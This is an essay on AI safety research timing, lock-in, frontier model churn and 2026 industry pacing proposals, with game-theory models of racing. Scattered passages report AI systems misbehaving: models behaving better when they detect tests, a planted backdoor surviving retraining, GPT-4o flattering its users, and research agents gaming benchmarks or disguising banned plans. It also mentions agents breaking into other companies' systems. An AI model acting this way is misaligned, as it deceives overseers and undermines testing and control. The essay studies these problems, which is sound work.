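Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. But in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It attributes the choice of light water largely to non-technical factors.

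Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, describes light water as the dominant reactor technology even though it is considered inferior to others, and presents this as a case of Arthur's theory. The US Navy adopted light water early and developed it heavily for submarines. By the time electricity companies began to order reactors, light water had years of engineering behind it, and it was well established before other designs were ready.

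A technology can therefore win because it suited its first customer, whose needs may be quite different from everyone else's. Something similar could happen in AI if designs that suit programmers, who can usually undo an agent's mistakes, spread to hospitals and banks. But the case is limited as evidence about safety, because Cowan claims that light water was worse, not specifically that it was less safe. We also can't observe how well other designs would have performed, because none received as much investment. And reactors last for decades, whereas a company can change its AI model in an afternoon if nothing else depends on it.

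### Are the famous examples true?

The main objection to lock-in theory is that its best-known examples are weak. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, point out that an early choice can persist without doing harm, for example when one of two equally good designs wins by chance. It can also turn out badly even though nobody could have known better. They argue that the market has failed only if people knew of a better option and had a feasible way to get it, but still ended up with the worse one. They consider such cases very hard to establish.

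A popular example is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with it although a rival layout, Dvorak, was much better, and he repeated a claim that a typist who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found serious problems with the evidence for this story. The ten-day claim is also doubtful because any employer with many typists could have easily profited by retraining them.

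Their other example is home video. Sony's Betamax reached the market two years before VHS, so by Arthur's logic it should have had the advantage. But VHS tapes were larger and could record for longer. Dr. Dobb's recounts that when Betamax extended its recording time to two hours, VHS went to four. VHS quickly overtook Betamax, and most buyers got the product they wanted.

This objection is only partly reassuring about AI. If everyone adopts a system whose dangers nobody could have foreseen, Liebowitz and Margolis would not call it a market failure, but the dangers would be just as real. Their video example also concerns recording time, which every buyer could judge, whereas customers can't easily tell that one AI agent is less likely than another to cause a disaster. The history of video recorders therefore suggests that a more capable AI system can displace an early leader, but it gives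 much less reason to expect that a safer one will.

### Seventeen leaders in 28 months

The most capable AI model has changed often. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a capabilities index. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, held first place between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it the longest of these, for 98 days.

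Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score, however small, as a change of leader, so some of these changes may be noise. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks. A stricter rule would moderately lengthen several of the leads, but even then, no model since GPT-4 seems to have held an entrenched lead in capability.

However, the ranking is of models, not companies, so a new leader can come from the same company as the old one. From early February to June 2026, a succession of OpenAI models held the top place, from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of the lead in June, well inside the margin of error. A customer could have used several leading models during those months without leaving OpenAI.

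The most capable model is also not necessarily the most used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the index for 84 days in 2024, but ChatGPT remained far more popular. Even when the leading model changes often, the industry can still be locked in to one general design. Car makers overtook one another for a century while nearly all of them sold cars with petrol engines. All 17 leaders were large language models, so it might be much harder for a safer system built on a different principle to become widely used than for a better language model.

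### Why customers stay

A business that connects an AI system to its own software has to write instructions for it, give it access to data, test the results and train staff. It has to repeat much of this work if it changes supplier. If a safer agent saved its buyer £20 a month, as in the earlier example, but switching to it cost £1,000, the change would take 50 months to pay for itself, and both agents would probably be obsolete by then.

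These costs vary widely. A company that uses a model only to summarise documents can often switch by changing a few lines of code, as Leike's point about programming interfaces implies. Some businesses send their requests through software that can choose between several suppliers. Coding agents may reduce these costs further by doing some of the rewriting. Costs are probably highest when a company has built a whole process around one agent and no longer employs the people who used to do the work.

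Habit can slow the replacement of a system even when users don't have to change supplier or lose any data. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users had become attached to the way GPT-4o answered, and so many complained that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, so this attachment delayed the replacement by about six months but did not prevent it.

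Models with published parameters persist in another way, because anyone who has a copy of one can keep running it. Most users will switch when a better model appears, so the old one may lose nearly all its market share, but a criminal who wants its weak safeguards needs only one copy. The developer can't add a filter to that copy or cut off its user. Anyone with a copy can also retrain it, which may make it less safe, as reasoning training did with the Qwen model that Huang and colleagues tested.

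### How long can a careful leader stay ahead?

Open models, which people can download, also limit how long a careful developer can be the only one with a given level of capability. From January to May 2026, the best open models were on average about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. If the leading developer spends much longer than that making a new model safe, someone else will probably have released a similarly capable open model with fewer precautions.

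A careful leader can expect a head start of roughly four months at most, and it may be shorter. Closed competitors are often less far behind the leader than open ones, as the median lead of seven weeks suggests. In the adoption model, a head start of seven weeks, or about 1.6 months, keeps a system that grows 90% as fast as its competitor in front for 16 months, compared with 40 months for a four-month head start.

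But four months may understate the gap. Epoch also measures the gap at eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. An open model with a similar overall score may lack a particular dangerous ability, such as finding unknown security flaws. A large model also needs expensive hardware, so most customers can't run it themselves even if downloading it is free.

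Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been further behind American ones, by an average of seven months since 2023 and never by less than four. This gap matters for rules that require every American developer to take precautions, because such rules would not put any of them behind a domestic rival. With a seven-month head start, a system that grows 90% as fast as its competitor would stay ahead for nearly six years, but one that grows half as fast would lose its lead after 14 months.

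On these figures, the size of the alignment tax matters more than the length of the head start. Developers have little influence over how soon others catch up, but a safer system that is almost as attractive as its rival can benefit from even a short lead. A safer system that performs much worse would need a lead of a year or more. GPT-4's lead on Epoch's index was just under a year, and no developer has had a lead of a year or more since.

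### Has wide deployment already happened?

The chatbot that spread first has largely stayed. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. The share of American firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. Nearly four in five firms therefore had not yet adopted their first system.

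These numbers measure how many people and firms use AI, but wide deployment also requires that replacing it be slow and costly. A developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight at little cost. Persuading hundreds of millions of people to switch to another company's chatbot would be much harder, so the services have reached wide deployment in this sense, although no particular model has.

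Autonomous agents are at an earlier stage. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. So many large companies are now deciding what their agents may do without approval, how much of their activity to record, and who can stop them. These decisions may be harder to reverse than the choice of a model, because a company will arrange its work around them. For example, a company that lets agents make payments without approval may later have no staff free to approve them.

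More capable successors don't exist yet, so it is too early to say that an unsafe version has won. But unlike the systems in the adoption model, they won't have to build up users from nothing. A newly released model can reach its developer's existing subscribers within days and act through the accounts and permissions that businesses have already given to earlier agents. A safer competitor would have almost no time to get established, so its safety methods would need to be ready before that release.

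The speed of this process also gives the developers with the most users a lot of influence. If one of them adopts a good precaution, that precaution can reach hundreds of millions of existing users. A small, careful company with an equally good method would first have to persuade people to switch or large developers to copy the method.

### Adding safety after release

If a developer can make a system safe after it has spread, it matters less which system spreads first. Companies that run models on their own computers can do this to some extent by retraining the model, adding a filter, or removing an agent's access to a tool. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and began withdrawing it within days, much faster than a maker of reactors or video recorders could have corrected a design.

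An update can only fix a fault that somebody has found. The hidden behaviour that Canale planted, for example, usually remained after retraining when the defender didn't know its trigger. Some models also behave better when they detect that they are being tested, so a developer could see good results after an update and wrongly conclude that the problem is gone. Even a known fault may remain after an attempted repair, as seems to have happened with the way Waymo's robotaxis behave around school buses.

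Updates also come too late for harm that can't be undone. An insulting answer does little damage before the developer corrects it, but an agent that publishes a company's customer records has done its damage before anyone looks for a fix. Releasing first and repairing afterwards is reasonable when failures are small, frequent and easy to see, but it is a bad plan for a system whose first serious failure could be a disaster, or one that could copy its own parameters to computers its developer doesn't control.

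Customers may also resist the repair. If a safer version requires permission more often, tasks will take longer for businesses that have planned their work around the old version, and some will ask to keep it. The developer then faces the same tradeoff between safety and performance as before the release, but now risks annoying paying customers, none of whom would have noticed the missing speed if the safer version had been released first.

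Some of the danger is also outside the developer's control. Suppose a company gave an agent the password to its payroll system in March, and the developer releases a more cautious model in June. The agent still has a working password until someone at the company remembers that it was shared and revokes it.

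## When does safety research have to be done?

Safety research has deadlines, because a result that comes after wide deployment can be worth far less than the same result a year earlier. For example, a more cautious model does less good after a company has given an earlier one its payroll password. But researchers who start long before a technology exists may study the wrong problem. Delay does the most harm to research that takes years no matter how many people work on it, or whose results developers need before they release a system. AI systems can now do some safety research within days, but so far mainly on faults that people already know how to measure.

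### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the value of doing the same work at different dates. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or something equally final.

Ord's reason for waiting is that we understand distant problems poorly, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer, then learn that another kind mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers also have better tools. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

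Other work is worth more when people do it early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner prevents more wasted effort. Training and better organisation bring benefits in all the years that follow. Ord estimated that an hour spent persuading others to join could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Nearsightedness hardly affects this kind of work, because trained people, money and political influence can move to whichever problem turns out to matter. Ord still wanted some technical research early, because researchers need results to learn whether a danger is real and to convince other scientists.

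Ord's advice assumed a distant deadline. In the survey he used, AI experts gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, and the most prominent researchers gave 2050. By 2026, researchers could study agents that had already broken into other companies' systems, so they were much less likely to work on an imaginary problem. Ord's reasoning implies that effort should shift toward direct research as the danger approaches, but nobody knows how close it is. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord accepts that the evidence can't settle when AI will transform the world, and asks how people should plan their work under that uncertainty.

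### Planning for two dates

Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to prepare for dangerous AI arriving soon, even if that is unlikely. If it does, few people will have had time to prepare, so each extra researcher matters more. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) assumes that nobody knows whether a safety problem needs ten years of one person's work or ten thousand. Under that assumption, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it.

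Suppose a dangerous system will arrive in five years with a probability of 20%, or in twenty years with a probability of 80%. Without our help, other people will do 100 researcher-years of useful work before the early date, or 1,000 before the late one. Each doubling adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, and work aimed at one date is useless for the other. We have 300 researcher-years to add. (All these figures are invented.)

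| Our 300 researcher-years | Gain if the system comes early | Gain if it comes late | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All for the late date | 0 points | 3.8 points | 3.0 points |
| All for the early date | 20 points | 0 points | 4.0 points |
| 180 for the early date, 120 for the late date | 14.9 points | 1.6 points | 4.3 points |

Preparing only for the more likely date gives the worst result. The best split brings total work to 280 researcher-years for the early date and 1,120 for the late one, in proportion to their odds of one to four. If we can add only 100 researcher-years, we should spend them all on the early date. In practice, much research helps for both dates, so the choice is less stark.

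Cotton-Barratt applied the same reasoning to AI arriving within 20 years of 2015 or in the five decades after that. The value of extra work on the early case, relative to the late one, is the product of three ratios: how likely the cases are, how relevant today's work is to each, and how much other work each will receive. With median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, this gives

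0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

so early-case work came out about three times as valuable. But only five to eight people estimated each number, and they disagreed widely. Multiplying their lowest answers gives 0.12, and multiplying their highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work today attracts more work later. That model gave 0.66, which favours the late case. He concluded only that neither case deserves neglect, and that the field was perhaps doing too little about the early one. He suspected that people avoid it because they will look foolish if the early date passes without incident.

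Funders face a similar choice between spending and saving. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that funders should probably spend more now. One funder it discusses, the FTX Foundation, was backed by a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, which shows that money saved for future research may be lost before researchers need it.

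### Work that more people can't speed up

Some safety work is easy to divide among many people. A thousand testers can try to trick a model on the same afternoon, each in a different way. Other work has to be done in stages, one after another. To learn whether a training method keeps agents honest during months of work, researchers have to train a model, watch it for months, find what went wrong, change the method and begin again.

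If a project contains S years of work that has to happen in sequence and W researcher-years that n people can share, it takes

S + W/n

years. Suppose S is 4 and W is 60. The table shows how many researchers the project needs if it starts with a given time left before the deadline.

| Years left at the start | Researchers needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 30 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 4.1 | 600 |
| 4 or fewer | No number is enough |

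A government that becomes alarmed five years before the deadline can still finish the project on time with six times the staff. If it waits another year, no amount of money will be enough. The formula also overstates how much extra staff would help, because new staff need training and large teams spend more time coordinating.

It is unclear how much safety research has to be done in sequence. Ord was least sure of this consideration among those he listed, and the business examples he knew suggested delays of a couple of years at most. Such a delay would have been a small part of the 25 to 35 years he expected to have, but it is a long time when leading models change every few weeks.

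### When delay reduces risk

Slowing AI development would give sequential research more time, but whether it reduces the total danger depends on where the danger comes from. State risk comes from having systems of a given capability, and it builds up for as long as they exist, like the risk of living below a weak dam. Step risk comes from moving to a more capable system, like the risk of a test flight.

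In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start with state risk alone, where the hazard rate (the chance of disaster per unit of time) depends only on the current level of technology. In this case, delay only lengthens our exposure. For example, if we must spend ten years at a level with a hazard rate of 1% a year before reaching a safe one, the chance of disaster is 9.5%. Moving twice as fast cuts that to 4.9%. If we stay at the dangerous level forever, disaster is eventually certain.

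A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an EA Forum post about an earlier model, objected that if growth halted for a thousand years, the hazard rate should drop to almost nothing, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. That objection describes step risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who call it transition risk, allow for it in their 2024 paper by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Covering the same ground at half the speed takes twice as long, so the total risk is proportional to

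speed^(ζ − 1)

At ζ = 2, halving the speed halves the total risk. At ζ = 1, speed makes no difference, because each new technology carries the same danger whenever it comes. At ζ = 0.5, halving the speed raises the total risk by 41%. For AI, ζ might exceed 1 if developers who release several systems at once have less chance to learn from each. For any ζ above zero, a complete halt is safest in this formula, because society never develops the later technologies, whereas a slowdown only delays them.

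Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect faster growth to reduce risk in many cases, partly because richer societies can give up more for safety. In one simulation, a ten-year leap forward raised the chance of long-term survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. In the revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may be high. But according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), there can be a maximum safe speed if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the speed of experiments.

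These results are a weak argument for accelerating AI alone. They mostly concern all technology speeding up together, including the tools that protect us, and the effect of wealth depends on governments using it sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective tools improve only as time passes, however fast dangerous technology advances. Speeding up the dangerous technology can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. The risk of accelerating AI therefore depends largely on whether safety research advances as time passes or as models become more capable.

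Real decisions usually involve both kinds of risk. Suppose existing systems carry a state risk of 1% a year, and releasing a much stronger one today would carry a step risk of 20%. Assume there is no further danger after the release. The table compares delaying the release while safety research halves the step risk every five years with delaying it while researchers learn nothing.

| Years of delay | Total risk if research succeeds | Total risk if researchers learn nothing |
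| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 14.4% | 23.9% |
| 8 | 13.8% | 26.2% |
| 20 | 19.2% | 34.5% |

Another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the step risk by more than the state risk it adds. In this example, waiting stops being worthwhile after about seven and a half years, even though research continues to make progress. State risk can also come from sources other than AI, such as the human drivers in the RAND simulation of driverless cars.

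### Half the time with each generation

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the view that a country should race to build AGI before its rivals. They argue that racing would leave too little time for safety research. If capability advances twice as fast, developers replace each generation of models in half the time, and researchers have half as long to use it before a more dangerous one arrives. Other things being equal, researchers will have made less progress on safety by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

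Suppose each generation lasts a year and 100 researchers study it, which gives 100 researcher-years. If each generation lasts six months instead, they have 50. Hiring another 100 researchers would restore the total, but a nine-month experiment would still finish three months after the next generation's release. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect competition to move both people and AI systems from safety work to capability work, so the number of safety researchers might not rise at all.

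The loss is smaller than the argument implies, because researchers can keep studying an old model after its successor appears, especially if they can download it, and some of what they learn will apply to the newer one. The loss is greatest when a developer needs the result to decide whether the successor is safe to release.

Such decisions matter a great deal in a simple model that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, a developer is safe while its most capable system stays within the range of capability it knows how to handle. Safety research widens that range, and tests show when the developer is about to exceed it. But the tests help only if the developer can then stop, and whether competing firms would accept the delay is a separate problem. Much of today's safety research consists of such tests, so racing between developers makes that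 research less valuable, even when it is done well.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that many dangers need political solutions, which have their own sequence of stages. Democracies need time to debate and pass laws, and rival countries need time to negotiate. A stronger AI model may help people draft an agreement, but it can't make two governments trust each other quickly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race would also encourage countries to weaken their safety rules.

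### Problems that appear only in strong models

Supporters of faster development can use Ord's point about nearsightedness to reply that some safety problems don't exist until models are capable enough to have them. For example, nobody could study how models behave when they recognise a test until they could recognise one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that it is often hard to tell whether findings from weak models will hold for stronger ones. If safety research depends on capable models, slowing their development also slows the research.

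This is a good reason not to pause too early. If researchers need two years with a certain kind of model before they can make its successor safe, a two-year pause gives them that time only if it starts after the model exists. But the reply supports reaching a level where the problem becomes visible and staying there long enough to solve it, not moving quickly through the dangerous levels.

### Can AI do the research in time?

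The other reply is that AI systems will do the safety research themselves. If thousands of agents can work day and night, a generation that lasts six months might give researchers more than enough time. Anthropic published a direct test of this idea in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

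For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one processor. To prevent easy gains, the rules banned copying answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

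Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. If training raised a model's score on a benchmark from 60% to 70%, the method had closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark did not improve.

The agents made progress on all ten faults. Models trained with their top methods also did better than the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better on almost every fault.

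Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, and overtook it after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, which could test about 150 methods and keep the best, whereas the people had to submit a proposal without trying it. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so a developer could afford far more attempts with agents.

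A smaller experiment came closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 examples, Sonnet raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The result doesn't mean that 60 hours of automated work can replace most of Anthropic's safety training, because the early version had already received some safety training and Sonnet optimised the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

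The agents sometimes cheated. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by luck, but some agents imitated the benchmark in their training data or disguised a banned plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. They caution that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

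For known faults with good benchmarks, the study suggests that developers could do much of the work late and cheaply. But the agents depended on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one existing approach. Removing the survey of earlier research reduced the share of the gap they closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, although this compared only one run with the survey and one without. People had also created the benchmarks. Early research can therefore become more valuable when automation arrives, much as Ord expected of work that builds a field.

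### Where automated research may still be slow or wrong

Agents can't optimise against a fault that nobody has thought to measure, and they make less progress when each experiment takes a long time. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for several days, a thousand parallel experiments still take several days, and the next round can't begin until someone has studied the results. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that safety may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They didn't test whether the corrections survive further training on other tasks.

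A more serious problem is deciding whether the research is correct. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could convince a developer that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. They distinguish tasks with a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem, from tasks where human judgement is unreliable, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future model's behaviour. If people reward agents for research that looks right, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that people don't notice.

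Combining the evidence is hard too. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. All three will miss it once in a thousand cases if their errors are independent, but may miss it as often as once in ten if they share a blind spot. Agents built from the same model and trained on the same data are especially likely to share blind spots, so a developer could collect many reassuring results that together provide little more evidence than a single test.

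Scientists in other fields often correct such mistakes by trying an idea and watching it fail. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this is unsafe when failure means releasing a system that people can't control. Automation may therefore produce candidate solutions quickly without shortening the time people need to learn which ones to trust.

### Which work loses most by coming late

Safety research that finishes after wide deployment can still make later models safer. How much it helps systems already in use depends on whether their developers can apply it and how much harm happens first.

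| Kind of safety work | Can more people or AI agents speed it up? | Value for systems already in wide use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filters and corrections for known faults | Usually | High if the developer runs the model, except for harm already done |
| Rules for what agents may do without approval | Partly | Lower, because businesses have already arranged their work around the agents |
| Safety material in pretraining | Partly, but training takes time | Low, unless the developer can retrain and replace the model |
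| Safeguards built into models that anyone can download | Partly | None for the copies people already have |
| Tests of whether a model is safe to release | Partly, but long trials take time | Low if the first failure could be a disaster |

Tests for rare or hidden dangers lose the most value when delayed, because their main purpose is to inform a decision about release. They often involve long trials and difficult judgements that automation has not yet replaced. Safeguards for downloadable models also have to be ready before release. The deadline for adding safety material to pretraining is slightly more flexible, since Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding it in the last 1% of pretraining.

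Work on filters for known faults can wait longest, provided the developer runs the model itself and an early failure would do little damage. Automated researchers also seem best able to speed up this work. A developer short of time should therefore start its long trials first, even if better filters would produce more impressive results this month.

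## Can developers slow to the pace of safety research?

Developers could give long safety trials more time by improving their systems more slowly. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies endorsed what they call pacing, which means limiting capability growth to the speed at which safety work advances. A company that slows alone, though, may lose its customers to one that doesn't. In formal models, competing companies sometimes pace without a law, but usually only when a disaster seriously threatens their own profits and they can trust or quickly check each other. Otherwise, a rule that binds every company reduces the risk far more than one company's restraint does.

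*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was "very hard".

### What the 2026 proposals would do

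In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They did not ask for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) describes the need for a way to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

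Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower capability gains so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", though he expected progress to still seem fast. He had changed his mind because AI systems had recently begun to play a growing part in building their successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well.

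Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check its training methods as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed on its own to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

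Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Customers would notice either kind of slowdown, but only Amodei's would give safety researchers more time before the next model exists.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls that monitor its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify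 these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The accord resembles Amodei's plan for outside evaluators but has nothing like his limits on progress.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic had already done voluntarily. In an early December critique, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi counts five principles, which Amodei presents as a minimum. One is a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

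### Rivals, China and the companies already ahead

Amodei responds to the worry about rivals by saying that companies can also compete to be more responsible, which he calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and he says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. thezvi objects that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence to set this example, which encourages others to race too. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei admits.

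China is a harder problem. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, so if American companies slowed down and Chinese companies kept to their present schedule, the slowdown could delay any given level of capability by at most about seven months. This is less than Amodei's extra year or two. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop its companies from copying American models.

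Those measures might lengthen the lead, but they make an agreement harder to reach. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance, as quoted in Alberto's newsletter commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

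IFP, an American policy organisation, recommends a more gradual approach. It wants the US government to use its existing talks with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. This would not slow developers yet, but the two governments could agree on a slowdown sooner if they already knew how to verify compliance.

Other critics suspect that pacing would protect the leading companies. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, only days after reportedly filing to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion. The company has an interest in the outcome, though the timing doesn't show that its warning was insincere. A rule that held every company to the same rate of progress would prevent those behind from catching up, but a limit on the most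 advanced system would let them keep advancing while the leader waited.

### When pacing pays more than racing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies that care only about profit would slow to the pace of safety research without a government forcing them to. At every moment, each company in their model chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is below 1. There is no risk as long as neither company's capability exceeds the level that safety research can handle. If either company exceeds that level, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

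Each year of full-speed progress raises a company's own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. Each company's profit therefore grows at α − β a year if both race, and at g(α − β) if both pace.

A profit of 1 a year that grows at rate x is worth 1/(r − x) today, where r is the rate at which the company discounts future profits. A constant hazard rate λ reduces this value in the same way as a higher discount rate. Starting from the safe limit, the two strategies are therefore worth

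racing together: 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

pacing together: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Suppose safety research advances at 40% of full speed (g = 0.4) and α − β is 0.05 a year. Profits then grow by 5% a year if both companies race and 2% if both pace. Racing adds three percentage points of growth, so it is worthwhile only if the hazard is below 3% a year. With a discount rate of 10% and a hazard of 5%, racing is worth 10 times the current annual profit and pacing 12.5 times.

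The hazard may also increase as companies get further ahead of safety research. For that case, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard at which racing would be worth the same. The condition keeps the same form.

### Three levels of danger

Even when pacing would make both companies better off, a company may not want to pace while its rival races. It would lose the growth from its own extra progress while its rival's progress continued to reduce its profits. This costs it (1 − g)α a year instead of (1 − g)(α − β). If α is 0.15 and β is 0.10, the cost is 9% a year. The possible outcomes for two companies that start level at the safe limit are then:

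| Effective hazard | Stable outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Below 3% a year | Racing |
| 3% to 9% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 9% a year | Pacing, but not constant racing |

In the middle range, each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. An agreement could therefore work without fines, provided each company believes the other will keep to it but will start racing again if cheated. Above 9%, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

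In the pacing strategy Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research. This strategy does not protect an established leader, and it works only if the companies are not already too far beyond the safe limit. With a hazard of 5% and the other values above, two companies at the same level would wait up to about 3.7 years for safety research to catch up, but would keep racing if the wait were longer.

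Faster safety research makes it easier for companies to slow to its pace, because they give up less growth. If the pace of safety research, g, rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the hazard at which joint pacing becomes worthwhile falls from 3% to 1.5%. However, if the hazard rises in proportion to how far companies go beyond the safe limit, a racing equilibrium can exist even when safety research moves almost as fast as capability.

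Companies in this model lose only their profits in a disaster. They would race at a hazard of 2% a year, or an 18% chance of disaster over ten years, even if the disaster killed people who had no share in the profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that cared about wider losses would be more willing to slow to the pace of safety research. They also find that cooperating companies sometimes earn more by taking turns developing beyond the safe limit than by staying within it, so an agreement that suits the companies can be unsafe for everyone else.

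### Why hidden models weaken restraint

Companies often use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Suppose a rival learns about progress only at release, after a delay L, and that a company that is pacing itself moves at a fraction g of full speed. A company that secretly switches from pacing to racing can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before anyone responds. With g = 0.4 and a delay of six months, the lead equals 3.6 months of full-speed progress. The rival can then start racing too, but it cannot close the gap because both companies are now moving at full speed.

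With the same values as before, the longest delay at which pacing remains stable depends on the hazard:

| Hazard | Longest delay |
| --- | --- |
| 3.1% a year | 2.5 months |
| 3.5% a year | 13 months |
| 5% a year | 4.6 years |
| 9% a year or more | Any delay |
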